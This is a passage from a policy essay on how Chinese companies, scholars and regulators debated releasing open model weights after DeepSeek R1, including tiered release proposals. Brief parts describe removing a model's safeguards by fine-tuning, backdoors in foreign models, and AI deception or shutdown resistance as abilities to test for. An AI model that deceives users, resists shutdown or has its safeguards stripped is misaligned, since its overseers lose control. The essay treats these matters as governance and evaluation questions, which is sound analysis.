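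Zhipu's reversal is better documented because Li Zixuan, the product director who compared open release to expanding a cake before taking a bite, explained it to ChinaTalk in November 2025. He said R1 had changed the leadership's thinking. In a passage quoted by Cheung and Wang, he said the company had realised that "you can be really famous for open sourcing your model" and still get some business in return. He was describing the kind of admiration any competitor might feel for DeepSeek.

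Alibaba, the company most associated with open models in 2023, became less open for a time after R1 and sold Qwen 3 Max only through its API. Its managers would have been among the first to notice if patriotic feeling had made closed models embarrassing, so their decision suggests that it had not. ByteDance kept its flagship model closed throughout.

The table sets the companies beside the law drafters and the standards committee TC260, whose positions also changed.

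| Who | Before R1 | After R1 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | April 2024: open models "make little sense" | Mid-2025: open-sources Ernie | Towards openness |
| Zhipu | 2024: flagship closed | November 2025: open release makes a company "really famous" | Towards openness |
| Alibaba | 2023: releases its models openly | 2025–26: keeps some of its best models behind an API, then publishes Qwen 3.8 Max | Away from openness, then back |
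| Zhang Linghan, Scholars' Draft | 2024: exempts free and open-source AI from the whole law | 2025: asks for "a more cautious approach" to frontier models | Towards caution |
| Zhou Hui, Model Law | 2024: conditional relief for open-source developers | 2026: adds duties concerning extreme risks | Towards caution |
| TC260 | 2024: first safety framework, with less on open models | 2025: second framework, with a discussion of open-weight risks | Towards caution |

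The two law professors' positions fit poorly with the claim that pride narrowed the debate. Zhang's group proposed its broadest exemption almost a year before R1, when Chinese open models were less capable. She and Zhou called for more caution after R1's release, when praising DeepSeek would have been easy. They may have seen that more capable open models raise new questions.

### Looking for a scientist who fell silent

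It is hard to find a convincing example of a scientist who warned against publishing weights in 2024 and then praised the practice, or stopped mentioning it, in 2025. Such a case would be the clearest evidence that DeepSeek's success narrowed what could be said.

In March 2025, Zheng Xiaolong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a co-author published *Discussion on open-source and closed-source technology models in era of artificial intelligence* (Zheng and Li, 2025) in the academy's bulletin. They praised DeepSeek and quoted *Nature* on how it had astonished the world, but also warned that malicious users might extract sensitive information from open models or use them to produce false information, and that attackers could inspect open code for weaknesses. They wanted the government to leave room for innovation while holding to the "risk bottom line", and wrote that enthusiasm for large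 models also calls for cool thinking.

Three months later, in the official magazine *People's Tribune*, Zheng described a Chinese division of labour in which the state provides the platform, companies run the business and scientists tackle the hardest problems. The passage, which Cheung and Wang quote, is about technological autonomy and a global innovation network, and its tone is warmer than the earlier article's. Zheng hadn't necessarily changed his mind, though. Both articles appeared after R1, and he may have written differently because the first was for scientists and the second for a political readership. The quoted passage also doesn't show whether the rest of the second article mentioned risks.

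Fu Ying's praise for open source in Paris, a few weeks after R1's release, may be another example of R1's influence. Yet at the same summit she spoke about "future AI risks" at a time of "technological explosion", according to Concordia AI. Showing that R1 had softened her view would require an earlier, harsher statement from her about open weights.

Official talk about AI safety didn't quieten in the weeks when enthusiasm for DeepSeek was at its height:

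- On 21 January 2025, Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that unchecked global competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect. He said that a driver who doesn't trust the brakes can't press the accelerator with confidence.
- In February, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan helped launch China's new safety association in Paris. The government's revised emergency plan listed AI safety among the risks to monitor, and Xi included AI in a Politburo session on public security.
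- DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba and Baidu were among 17 companies that had endorsed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. CAICT asked them to report on their implementation by 15 March.

These examples show that an expert could talk about AI risk in the spring of 2025 without contradicting the leadership, so safety talk in general was probably not discouraged. But none of them was a warning about releasing weights, so criticism of open release may still have been.

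Pride in DeepSeek's success did not stop people from criticizing Chinese AI. In January 2026, a year after R1 had seemed to show that China was catching up, Zhipu co-founder Tang Jie said that the gap between Chinese and American models might not have narrowed at all. His remark was blunter than most warnings about open release.

Published statements don't show which articles editors refused or writers decided not to write. A count of published warnings could also mislead in either direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese journals ran 20 articles on open models in 2024, of which eight warned of serious dangers, and 100 in 2025, of which 25 did. The number of warnings would have more than tripled, but their share would have fallen from 40% to 25%. Someone who follows the specialist literature would see a livelier debate, while a casual reader would mostly see praise.

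### Pride, endorsement, imitation or chips

Four nearly simultaneous developments could have made Chinese views of open release friendlier after R1. Telling their effects apart requires looking for changes that only one of them would produce.

| Possible cause | What one would expect if it were the main one | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| National pride | Critics go quiet after R1, and again after the next Chinese success | Much proud writing, but criticism continues |
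| Official endorsement | Views change after signals from leaders, and companies describe pressure | Liang met Xi soon after R1, but laboratory leaders report no pressure |
| Commercial imitation | Companies change more than scholars, and close models again when openness doesn't pay | Fits Zhipu, Baidu and Alibaba well |
| Shortage of chips | Openness follows the shortage, and companies with more chips are less open | The shortage is older than R1, and its effect is hard to isolate |

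Commercial imitation is the explanation with the most direct support. Li Zixuan gave it as Zhipu's reason, and the timing of Baidu's changes suggests that it was responding to a competitor. Meinhardt and colleagues write that users liked DeepSeek's models because they were free to use and adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, even where other models performed better. Robin Li had argued that only closed models could earn the money to pay for talent and computing power. DeepSeek showed that an open model could win users all over the world, and a company that wants customers has to take that seriously, whether or not it is patriotic.

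The laboratory leaders who spoke to Alvin Wang Graylin in July 2026 also said that they faced no government pressure to close their weights. Writing with colleagues, Graylin concluded that commerce drove openness more than politics did. The leaders' testimony is useful but not conclusive, because a Chinese executive has little reason to tell a foreign visitor about political pressure, and a company may anticipate what officials want without being asked.

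Official endorsement is hard to separate from pride because the same events produced both. By meeting Liang, Xi honoured a successful founder and also signalled to every other company which kind of success the leadership liked. Official support for open source had existed since at least 2017, so it can't explain on its own why Zhipu and Baidu changed in 2025. But the meeting could have led companies to treat an old slogan as practical guidance. Minutes of company meetings, or instructions from propaganda officials to editors, would settle much of this, but neither is public.

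The chip shortage is an even less straightforward explanation. Cheung and Wang argue that China publishes weights partly to make up for its lack of computing power, by letting developers elsewhere improve the models. Yet American export controls had restricted China's supply of advanced chips since 2022, and Zhipu's flagship was still closed in 2024. Robin Li even cited the scarcity of computing power as a reason to keep models closed, since he thought companies had to sell closed models to afford enough computing power. The shortage probably made openness more attractive once R1 had shown that it could work. One way to isolate the shortage's effect would be to check whether a company that obtained many more chips then kept its next model closed.

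Pride in China's open approach is common in print. In a 2026 opinion article for 环球网, the website of the newspaper Global Times, Wang Yuanfeng writes that American companies treat data as the "new oil" while China treats it as water. He describes the closed American route as "winning alone" and the Chinese one as sharing. China Daily's *AI development should be innovative, inclusive and cooperative, not zero-sum* (2026) likewise presents closed and open models as opposing paradigms, with closed models locking the benefits of AI within a handful of companies.

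Writing like this presents openness as China's contribution to the world and closed weights as what American monopolists want. A Chinese scientist who says "this model should stay closed" then appears to take the American side, which is a deterrent even if nobody punishes the statement. This probably affects the words people choose, because the same scientist can say "this capability needs a security assessment" and sound like a responsible supporter of Chinese open source.

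### What vanished and what changed its vocabulary

Robin Li's claim that open models are too weak to matter largely disappeared after R1 because the evidence went against it. His related point, that nobody can read a model's parameters the way they can read Linux's code, has lasted better.

Concern about misuse took a more technical form. Around mid-2025, researchers in Guangzhou and Beijing were designing models that would stay safe when someone retrained them for harmful purposes. They probably believed that downloaded weights can be dangerous, but a paper on fine-tuning doesn't come across as criticism of DeepSeek. In November, within a year of R1's release, CAICT, a research academy under a government ministry, criticised three of the country's best-known developers. It published tests of coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against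 use in cyberattacks, as AI Safety in China reported.

Other critics used the language of responsibility. *Open-Source AI* (2025), a research report on the website of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, appeared in July, six months after R1. Its introduction says that disputes over the value and risks of open-source AI have grown fiercer in recent years, to the point that people disagree about what the term means. The report warmly welcomes open source but says that the benefits won't come by themselves, and it ends by proposing "responsible open-source AI". Zhang Linghan and He Jiaxin used much the same idea, "responsible innovation", in the title of their law article that year.

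Legal scholars kept publishing critical work throughout the period. Zhou Hui's article on governing open-source models came out in 2024, and Zhang and He's followed in 2025. Huang Li's 2026 article on the "uncertainty risk" of open-source models goes further than either, because it would forbid the release of some weights altogether. According to Cheung and Wang, a major project of the National Social Science Fund supported her research. State support for the strictest proposal in the field suggests that scholars could still question open release.

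The regulators' own documents are the strongest evidence that DeepSeek's success did not narrow what could be said. In September 2025, TC260 published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. Sheehan and Singer call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. The framework warns that faults in an open base model could spread to everything people build on it, and that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". The only remedy it proposes is to assess faults in base models more thoroughly.

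Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, reports that the framework's preface attributes the update to breakthroughs "beyond expectation", including powerful reasoning models. R1 was the most famous Chinese model of that kind, so the success that supposedly made criticism harder seems to have been one reason officials started to write about the danger. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) adds that people may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy. It also criticizes closed models for rules that outsiders can hardly audit.

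Sheehan and Singer also mention a commentary by Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who considered the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important changes in version 2.0. He wrote that it had brought existential risks, such as people using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction or AI behaving uncontrollably, into policy considerations.

Putting a warning in technical or legal language narrows its audience, though. A newspaper reader can easily understand and argue about a ban on publishing weights, but a clause about "the propagation of security flaws" mostly reaches specialists. The debate may have been quite open and still, as Geopolitechs judged in 2025, have had little effect on policy.

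Experts may also choose their wording to persuade regulators. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. He judged that proposals built around AI escaping human control were unlikely to get far, and that proposals against criminals who use AI for cyberattacks or weapons had better prospects. An expert who wants a hearing might therefore talk about hackers and leave the more speculative worry for another occasion. A reader who searches for "loss of control" might then conclude that the debate had narrowed, but this choice of wording has little to do with DeepSeek.

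### Mythos and the case for holding a model back

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected American organisations, because the model could find and exploit software flaws by itself. This made the danger concrete in the Chinese debate, since people no longer had to imagine a model that could attack important software. It also gave companies a new reason to withhold their best models, which was that the models were too capable. This was more flattering than the reason Robin Li had given, that companies needed the revenue.

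Mythos mattered more to China because Chinese models were not far behind. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 soon became the first Chinese language model to rank among the world's top three on leading benchmarks, according to Shen (2026) in the South China Morning Post. Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen that China might, like the United States, find such models "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form". Shen's article appeared on 8 July, a day after Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met companies to discuss limits. CNAS notes that the options went as far as barring public release.

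Mythos also brought AI safety back into relations between China and the United States. In May, ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* described the subject as suddenly back on the agenda for the two presidents' summit, after Mythos had upset everyone's expectations about frontier AI. A Chinese expert who raised the dangers of powerful models was now talking about something Xi was about to discuss with Trump.

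It is hard to say how much of the change Mythos itself caused. Chinese models were improving quickly in the same months, and officials would have faced the question eventually. Most of the people who publicly linked Mythos to Chinese open weights were foreign analysts, whose predictions about Beijing are not evidence of what Chinese officials thought. The official evidence is less direct. The preface to version 3.0 of TC260's framework lists a leap in AI's ability to automate cyberattacks first among the new risks, but it doesn't name Mythos.

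### Kimi K3 as a second R1

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, the day before Xi's speech in Shanghai, and released the weights on 27 July. Xu Youyang (2026), in *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”*, gives the model's size as 2.78 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of which are used for each piece of text it processes. Chinese readers immediately compared it with DeepSeek. On 17 July the popular technology account 老编聊科技 (2026), in *Kimi K3实测*, quoted a blogger who called the model "another DeepSeek R1 moment", and noted with satisfaction that Elon Musk had found it impressive.

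K3 therefore offers a second test of the pride hypothesis. If success makes it harder to talk about limits, doing so should have been particularly hard in the last two weeks of July 2026. The foreign reaction should have made it harder still. Semafor reported on 28 July that the American government was threatening Chinese AI companies with sanctions and that Beijing was promising to retaliate. During such a dispute, a Chinese warning about Chinese models can easily sound like support for the American side.

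Some of the coverage fit this expectation. In *Open-source AI fuels global tech ecosystem*, Cheng Yu (2026) described in China Daily how GLM-5.2 had helped contain the attack on Hugging Face, and presented Chinese open models as a reliable fallback when closed ones reach their limits. But on the same day, when Moonshot also published K3's weights, the state broadcaster's commentary account Yuyuan Tantian published the article that contains both the pride and the limits.

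In the title of its article, Yuyuan Tantian promises to break "Western prejudice" against open models. It accuses Western critics of calling these models a security threat because the label can justify almost any restriction, from export controls to shutting a country out of global supply chains. It scoffs at the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton for comparing the release of large open models to selling nuclear weapons in shops, and asks who should get to define AI's safety, risks and future.

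The article then says that China's support for openness does not mean every capability should spread unconditionally. It cites people in the industry who suggested that companies could open basic capabilities, restrict some frontier ones, and put the riskiest behind access controls and safety tests. On this view, the real choice is now between a blanket blockade and graded governance rather than between open and closed.

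The order of the argument probably matters. An ordinary reader first reads that the foreign critics are hypocrites, and then that some capabilities are too dangerous to publish, which is roughly what many of those critics had been saying. State media carried the warning despite national pride, but that pride influenced how the writers introduced it. Pride may even have made the warning easier to accept, because limits now appeared as a Chinese policy instead of a concession to Washington.

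Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of a model as capable as K3. Webster concludes that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. He adds that they also stood to gain from openness, since DeepSeek had shown that China was less far behind than the world, and probably many Chinese officials, had believed.

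Graylin offers three explanations for why the laboratories were relaxed despite reports of planned restrictions. They might not have heard about the plans yet, officials might have disagreed among themselves, or the restriction might have been narrower than a general move to closed weights. If any of these is right, the companies' confidence in the summer of 2026 was a poor guide to how long it would last.

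By December, nearly two years after R1's success was supposed to have settled the question of open release, DeepSeek had changed its language. In its new risk policy, the company accepts that a developer has less control over a model once the weights are out, as Liu Xiaojie reports, but still commits to open release. Cheng's article on the policy ran for Chinese readers under a headline that not every model can be open-sourced, a point DeepSeek was now making itself.

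## Proposals to set release rules by capability

Several Chinese legal scholars have proposed ways to decide which models are too dangerous to publish. Most of them favour tiered governance (*fenji guanli*, 分级管理), in which the rules get stricter as a model becomes more capable or riskier. Cheung and Wang concluded in August 2026 that Beijing was converging on such a system, though discussion of it was still confined to legal scholars and the Party's media.

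The scholars agree much more on setting release rules by capability than on how to sort the models. Chen Bing would sort them by their importance to the state, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe by their capability and how far they can spread, and Huang Li by whether they have particular dangerous abilities. The same model could therefore face a ban under one proposal and a safety assessment under another.

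### Chen Bing's three tiers

Chen presented his scheme at the Supreme People's Court's roundtable in May 2026. He divided open-source technology into three tiers:

- **Basic and general-purpose technology** would go through a filing process with a regulator.
- **Strategic and frontier technology** would need a security assessment and face substantive export controls.
- **Core technology that bears on national security** would in principle stay closed. Its developer could at most open it in a limited way, within a strictly controlled scope.

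Filing is the lightest of these requirements, but it would still be stricter than China's existing rules, which exempt open releases from filing. How much stricter depends on whether developers only have to notify the regulator or must also wait for a response. A student could manage a notification, but a wait of several months would deter many small projects.

Export controls in the frontier tier would in practice restrict the open publication of weights, because people abroad can download a file from a public website as easily as people in China can. A company could still deliver the weights privately to Chinese customers. Limited release in the core tier might work the same way, with a bank or ministry receiving a copy under contract. Cheung and Wang similarly expect the most sensitive models to be confined to domestic use.

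Chen draws his lines by a technology's strategic value, which isn't quite the same as its danger to the public. A training method that halves the computing power a model needs would not help anyone poison a reservoir, but officials might call it core technology because it helps China compete with the United States. A more dangerous model that any rival could easily build might rank lower. An official who applied Chen's scheme could therefore be protecting either safety or security, since *anquan* means both.

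In their account, Cheung and Wang don't say which agency would run the assessments or how to tell frontier technology from core technology. A court can decide disputes over technology and advise other judges, but it can't create an export control, so the roundtable gave the scheme an influential audience but no legal force.

### Liao and Zhang's levels of dissemination risk

Liao and Zhang studied American and European rules on open-source AI before making their recommendations for China. They look at what a model can do and also at who can get hold of it. AI Safety in China summarises their levels as follows:

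- **Limited dissemination risk** covers models with low capability or restricted distribution.
- **Medium dissemination risk** covers models with both civilian and harmful uses whose distribution risks are controllable.
- **High dissemination risk** covers highly capable models that would pose serious threats if malicious people acquired them.

Because the criteria for the lowest level are joined by "or", a very capable model can qualify if only a few organisations receive it. A company can therefore reduce its obligations by changing only how it releases a model, which gives it a reason to consider options between a hosted service and a public download.

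The middle level is harder to apply to open weights. A developer can control distribution while it chooses who receives the weights, but not after posting them publicly. A freely downloadable model with some harmful uses therefore doesn't fit the description of medium risk very well, even if it isn't capable enough for the high level. Officials would have to decide whether "controllable" refers to the copies or to the harm people could do with them.

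Liao and Zhang propose a permanent Open Source AI Risk Assessment Center, where industry, safety experts and regulators would agree on common procedures, methods and standards for evaluating risk. The centre would address the gaps they see in assessing and tracking open models and in monitoring foreign models for backdoors, hidden features that let an outsider manipulate a system.

The newsletter describes their controls on the spread of high-capability models as potential, which fits the authors' view that regulation isn't urgent yet. They had reached that view by spring 2026, before Kimi K3. Building the centre first made sense before K3 and still does, because the assessors need practice before a difficult case arrives. Giving industry a seat is more debatable. Companies know their models best and own much of the hardware needed for testing, but they would be helping to write the standards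 for their own releases.

### Huang Li's negative list

Huang's proposal is the strictest and simplest. She wants the government to keep a "negative list" of model types whose weights nobody may publish, and to allow the release of all others. As Cheung and Wang describe it, the list would cover any model whose weights could help someone find system vulnerabilities or work out how to synthesise the components of biological or chemical weapons.

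A company can use such a list to judge roughly whether its model is covered, instead of guessing whether an official will consider it "strategic". The list also doesn't apply to hosted services, so a company could still sell access to a listed model through an API.

The proposal's reach depends largely on how officials would read "could". Most general-purpose models can help someone work out how to make a toxic compound, but so can a chemistry textbook. The entry on vulnerabilities is even broader. Read literally, it would bar most of China's leading open models, because nearly any model that programs well can find some flaws in software. The entry might also refer to flaws in the systems that run the model, which attackers can look for by studying its parameters. In that case, it would cover almost every open model.

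A workable version of the list would need a capability threshold for each subject. For example, the government could bar only models that find serious flaws existing tools miss, or that help a trained chemist noticeably more than a search engine does. But the list would then require the same kind of testing as a tiered system and would be less simple.

### Graded regulation in the law journals

Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, Zhou Hui, and Zhang Linghan all favour what Cheung and Wang call "tiered and classified regulation". This means sorting models into tiers by how serious the risk is and into classes by kind, such as what people use them for. A model that reads X-rays and one that writes advertisements might face different rules even if they are equally capable.

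Zhang Huibin and Xu support tiered release, and they also argue that open weights spread Chinese technology and protect China's independence. Much of that benefit would be lost if most strong models stayed closed, so they have good reason to want a small restricted tier. Cheung and Wang cite the pair's support for tiering but do not describe where Zhang and Xu would draw the lines.

Zhou's Model Law has included a negative list since its first version in 2023, but the list has a milder effect than Huang's. Companies would need a licence from a national AI authority for products on the list but would only have to file other products. The draft by Zhang Linghan's group would exempt free and open-source models from the extra duties for "critical" AI.

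| Proposal | What it measures | Where the lines fall | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Bing | Importance to the state | Basic; strategic and frontier; core to national security | Regulators, unnamed | Filing; security assessment and export controls; no release or limited release |
| Liao and Zhang | Capability and spread | Limited, medium and high dissemination risk | A permanent centre assesses the risk | Possible controls on spread at the high level |
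| Huang Li | Particular dangerous abilities | On or off a negative list | The government | Weights stay private if listed, otherwise free to publish |
| Zhou Hui (Model Law) | Importance and possible harm | On or off a negative list | A national AI authority | Licence if listed, otherwise filing |
| Zhang Linghan (Scholars' Draft) | Whether the AI is "critical" | Critical or ordinary, with free and open-source AI exempt | Regulators | Risk assessments and emergency plans for critical AI |
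| Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei | Level and kind of risk | Not specified | Not specified | Stricter rules at higher levels |

### One model under every proposal

In this invented example, a company in Hangzhou has trained a model called Heron. When testers give it 100 widely used programs, it finds a serious flaw in 30 of them, compared with 12 for the best model already available for download. In biology, it is no more helpful than a search engine. The company wants to release the weights for free on Hugging Face under the MIT License.

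Chen would not treat Heron as basic technology. Heron would need a security assessment and export-control clearance. If the assessors found that it could break into Chinese power stations or banks, they might move it to the core tier. The company could then perhaps supply it to selected defenders in China, but could not post it on a public website.

Liao and Zhang would probably place a public release of Heron at the high level, because criminals could do serious harm with the model. If the company gave Heron only to 200 vetted security teams, the distribution would be restricted and the model could drop to the lowest level. Those teams might leak it, so the centre would have to decide how many recipients a restricted release can have.

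Under Huang's list, the company could not publish Heron's weights, even though the model is weak in biology, because one listed ability is enough to rule out release. The company could still offer Heron as a hosted service, or publish the weights after training away its skill at finding flaws. DeepSeek is researching a similar approach, limiting some abilities of its open models. Its engineer Gao Xi said in Wuzhen that this work would be an important milestone once it matured, according to Guangming Online.

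Zhou's Model Law would require a licence for Heron if the national authority had listed models of its kind. Zhang Linghan's 2024 text would allow the release if Heron counted as free and open-source, although her later call for caution weighs against it. Zhang Huibin and Xu would want Heron treated more strictly than an ordinary model, but it isn't clear whether that would stop the release.

Except for the 2024 exemption, all the proposals detailed enough to apply would prevent the company from uploading Heron without asking anyone. They would place few or no restrictions on a small model that sorts bird photographs. None would make the company destroy Heron or stop using it.

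The proposals differ most over what the company could do next. Chen's assessment and Zhou's licence could both end in approval, so the company would gather evidence, fix problems and apply. Liao and Zhang's proposal gives it a reason to choose its recipients carefully. Huang's gives it a reason to remove the dangerous ability. That is the best result for safety if the removal lasts, but a poor one if somebody can train the ability back in a few days.

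If an American laboratory published an equally strong model a month later, releasing Heron would add much less risk, because criminals would already have something as good. A security assessment could take this into account. Under a list that simply names the ability, the Chinese company would still have to keep Heron private while its customers downloaded the American model.

### Measuring a model before release

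All of these proposals require someone to assess a model before its release, and Chinese researchers don't yet agree on how to do this. Jia Kun, Zhang Yuxin and colleagues, including the internet-security specialist Fang Binxing, write in *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (2026) that existing schemes for classifying and grading the risks of language models are fragmented. The researchers separate risks inside a model from risks in how people use it, and have AI systems and human experts record real incidents on standard "risk label cards". They then score the risks with a modified form of DREAD, a method from software security, and rate them high, medium or low.

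DREAD in its usual form rates a threat on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. A simple average of these ratings can rank a minor threat above a far more harmful one. Suppose a model's help with a pathogen scores 10 for both damage and affected users, but only 2, 2 and 1 on the rest because an attack would be difficult. Its average is 5. A trick that makes a chatbot insult customers might score 2 for damage and 4 for affected users, but 10, 10 and 9 on the rest, for an average of 7. A modified version can give damage more weight, but somebody has to choose the weight, and that choice largely determines which models companies may publish.

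Another limit of scoring past incidents is that a new model's most worrying ability may be one that nobody has abused yet. Testing the model directly is better, though the results vary by chance. Suppose a rule restricts any model that completes a simulated network attack in more than 10% of runs, and a model's true success rate is 20%. In ten runs, it has a 38% chance of succeeding at most once and so avoiding restriction. In 50 runs, its chance of avoiding restriction falls to about 5%. More runs also make it less likely that a harmless model is restricted. A model with a true rate of 5% has a 9% chance of being restricted after ten runs and a 4% chance after 50.

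The longer test is cheap for a company that trains frontier models. UK AISI put the cost of a long attempt with one of Anthropic's models at $85, so 50 runs would cost $4,250. The objection that capabilities are hard to measure is therefore much weaker for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, where testers can't run the attack even once and have to rely on substitutes such as written questions.

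Chinese officials are doing some of the preparatory work for release rules based on capability. In March 2026 TC260, the standards committee, set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, AI Safety in China reported. In April the committee listed the classification and grading of "AI application security" among its priorities for the year. Applications are easier to grade than weights because they have a known purpose and operator, but the committee could reuse some of the methods to grade weights.

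### What happens after the test

Jia reports the bluntest industry objection to tiering, which Liu Dayiheng of Alibaba made at Wuzhen. Liu described a scheme that sorts models into classes A, B and C, restricting access to the strongest, opening the weakest to everyone and attaching conditions to those in between. He called the approach flawed because later training might unlock latent abilities. He thought tiering could hardly solve the problem at its root, and that people should look outside the model, to laws and industry norms. Zhejiang Online's *数智新侠影* (2026) adds infrastructure to his list.

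He is right about the tests, but his conclusion doesn't quite follow. If testers tend to underestimate models, the natural response is to set the line lower or test more thoroughly. Dropping the line would make the error worse. Laws and norms don't remove the need for a line either, because a law has to specify which models it covers, and applying it equally to the bird-sorting model and to Heron would be absurd.

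Deliberate tampering makes the problem worse, so the assessors should test both the model the company intends to publish and the model that people could make from its weights. For the second, they would remove the refusals, train the model on hacking examples, give it good tools, and then measure its capabilities.

Release rules should also leave a margin for improvements made after release. Suppose officials restrict models that score 50 or more on some test. A candidate scores 40 as the company built it and 46 after assessors fine-tune it. If similar models have gained three points in the two years after release, the forecast is 49 and the company may publish the weights. If they have gained six, the forecast is 52 and it may not. It is uncomfortable to base the decision on an estimate of how much other people will improve the model, but a rule without a margin assumes that they won't improve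 it at all.

A wide margin keeps some harmless models private. That mistake is easier to correct than releasing a dangerous model, because officials can approve a model later but can't recall one once its weights are public.

Altered versions also create a practical difficulty, because a retrained model may belong in a higher tier than the approved original. An assessment centre testing one version a day would need about 274 years for Qwen's 100,000 derivatives alone, so it could not assess every version. It could instead test only versions with warning signs, such as training data about hacking or advertised skill at attacks, but this would miss people who hide what they have done or never publish their version.

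### Size as a shortcut

A rule based on size would avoid most of this testing, because the company knows how many parameters its model has before training begins, and anyone with the weights can count them. None of the Chinese proposals sorts models by size alone, but officials short of time and testers may find such a rule tempting. The EU's AI Act already uses a related shortcut, presuming that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

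A limit of one trillion total parameters would cover both Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, which has 2.4 trillion, according to CCTV's *焦点访谈｜开源共享赋能创新 中国AI智惠世界* (2026). But K3 uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each piece of text, so it would fall far below a one-trillion limit on parameters in use. Officials would have to choose which number to limit, and companies would design their next models accordingly.

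Size is also becoming a worse guide to ability, as the success of the much smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash suggests. Small models may even be more worrying to publish than large ones, because more people can run them. A company could also stay below the size limit by training a small model on a large one's answers and publishing only the small one.

Size still works reasonably well as a trigger for testing. Officials could require a full assessment of every model above a certain size, and of smaller models that do unusually well on a short set of hacking or biology tests. This would spare the bird-sorting model a full assessment without exempting models with dangerous skills just because they are small.

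### Lists of dangerous abilities

Huang's list covers weapons and system vulnerabilities, but not deceiving users, resisting shutdown or helping to build more powerful AI systems. A model could be alarming in any of these ways even if it couldn't help anyone make a chemical weapon. CAICT's benchmark already covers deception and loss of control, so a government that adopted Huang's two entries unchanged would have a narrower list than the one its own ministry's researchers use.

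Entries can also become too strict. If defenders learn to repair a certain kind of flaw within a day, a model that finds such flaws is no longer very dangerous, and keeping it on the list only deprives honest users. The government should therefore review the list at fixed intervals and be able to remove entries as well as add them. Companies would want notice of new entries, because one could apply to a model that has already taken months and a great deal of money to train. But delay is hard to justify if the danger is serious, and some companies might rush out a release before the new entry takes effect.

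Chen's categories would last longer because they are vaguer. "Strategic and frontier" will still have a meaning in five years, whatever models can do by then. But a company can't tell in advance which tier will apply to it, and an official can move it to another tier without changing the rule. Combining the two approaches would probably work best, with a broad power to review frontier models in the law itself and a detailed list of abilities in a technical standard that experts can revise quickly.

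Any list also has to specify what counts as a release, and Huang's list covers weights. When Moonshot published K3, it also released a technical report and three of the training methods behind the model, and a Moonshot engineer told CCTV that others could use the techniques to train their own models. Feng Wen (冯雯), chief architect of the Chinese AI company MiniMax, said in Wuzhen that companies now share experimental data and engineering solutions as well as weights. A rival with enough computing power could use that material to rebuild a dangerous ability even if the weights stayed private. Chen's scheme could cover such material because it applies to technology in general, but it could also restrict ordinary scientific papers.

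### Foreign laboratories

A Chinese rule on publishing weights doesn't stop foreign laboratories from publishing theirs. If a foreign company releases an equally capable model, criminals can use that instead, and the Chinese company has lost customers without preventing misuse. This is a serious objection to any national rule, but it is weaker for China than for most countries, because a Chinese rule would cover the most important releases if the strongest downloadable models are Chinese. CCTV reports that Chinese models account for 41% of downloads on the largest open-model platform, and that the world's largest open model was Chinese in nine of the previous twelve months.

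Even then, the rule mainly gives defenders more time. If a foreign laboratory would match Heron in eight months, keeping Heron private gives them eight months to find and repair the flaws it can exploit, though that time is of little use unless they get early access to the model.

The rule would work better if other countries had similar ones. At Wuzhen, John Higgins, chair of the International AI Governance Association, proposed common evaluations and a cross-border certification system, according to Guangming Online. Also at Wuzhen, Cyrus Hodes, the founder of AI Safety Connect, called for leading AI countries to coordinate on safety, China Daily reports. At the first meeting of TC260's new working group, Zhou Bowen suggested that countries might recognise each other's test results.

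Governments would find it much easier to accept the same test results than to agree on a limit for release. Two governments could agree that a model breaks into networks in 20% of attempts, and one could permit its release while the other doesn't. But with shared results, each government would at least know what the other was allowing, and companies would find it harder to seek out the most lenient tester.

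### What each camp would give up

Tiering appeals to people in both camps because most models are harmless and the debate is about only a few. Alibaba's hundreds of Qwen models include many small ones that students use for experiments. A rule that applied only to the strongest models in each generation would leave nearly all of the Qwen models unrestricted.

The safety camp would have to accept that companies could publish most models after only a filing, and that testers would occasionally approve a model they shouldn't have. Those who think no frontier model should ever have open weights would not get their way, since one that passed its assessment could be released. In return, the most dangerous models would face an outside check before release.

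The pro-openness camp would give up a company's freedom to choose when to publish its best model. This is a bigger loss than the small number of affected models suggests, because a company's best model is the one that makes it famous. The company would also have to show outsiders test results it might prefer to keep private. According to Zhejiang Daily's *三问AI开放共生* (2026), Higgins conceded that testing, evaluation and standards may leave developers feeling slowed down and even frustrated, but thought society needs something it can trust.

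A certificate from a respected assessor might help companies win over customers who worry about where a model came from. Higgins's friend, who chairs a bank, worries about using open-source AI there because it is sometimes impossible to tell a model's origin. Small companies without a famous name would probably benefit most from certification.

Tiering could also settle part of the dispute over liability if developers earned relief by meeting their tier's requirements. The Supreme People's Court gave judges some guidance on relief in an opinion on AI disputes issued on 7 September 2026. Under the opinion, which the lawyer You Yunting quotes in *最高院出台新规：开源AI软件如何做风险披露才能真正免责？* (2026), courts should weigh an open-source developer's safety measures and disclosures and grant suitable relief. They may also excuse people who share free code modules and publicly explain the modules' functions and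 risks. You Yunting found only standard disclaimers in the licences of DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Under a tiered system, a short statement of risks might be enough for a bird-sorting model, while a model like Heron would need full test results.

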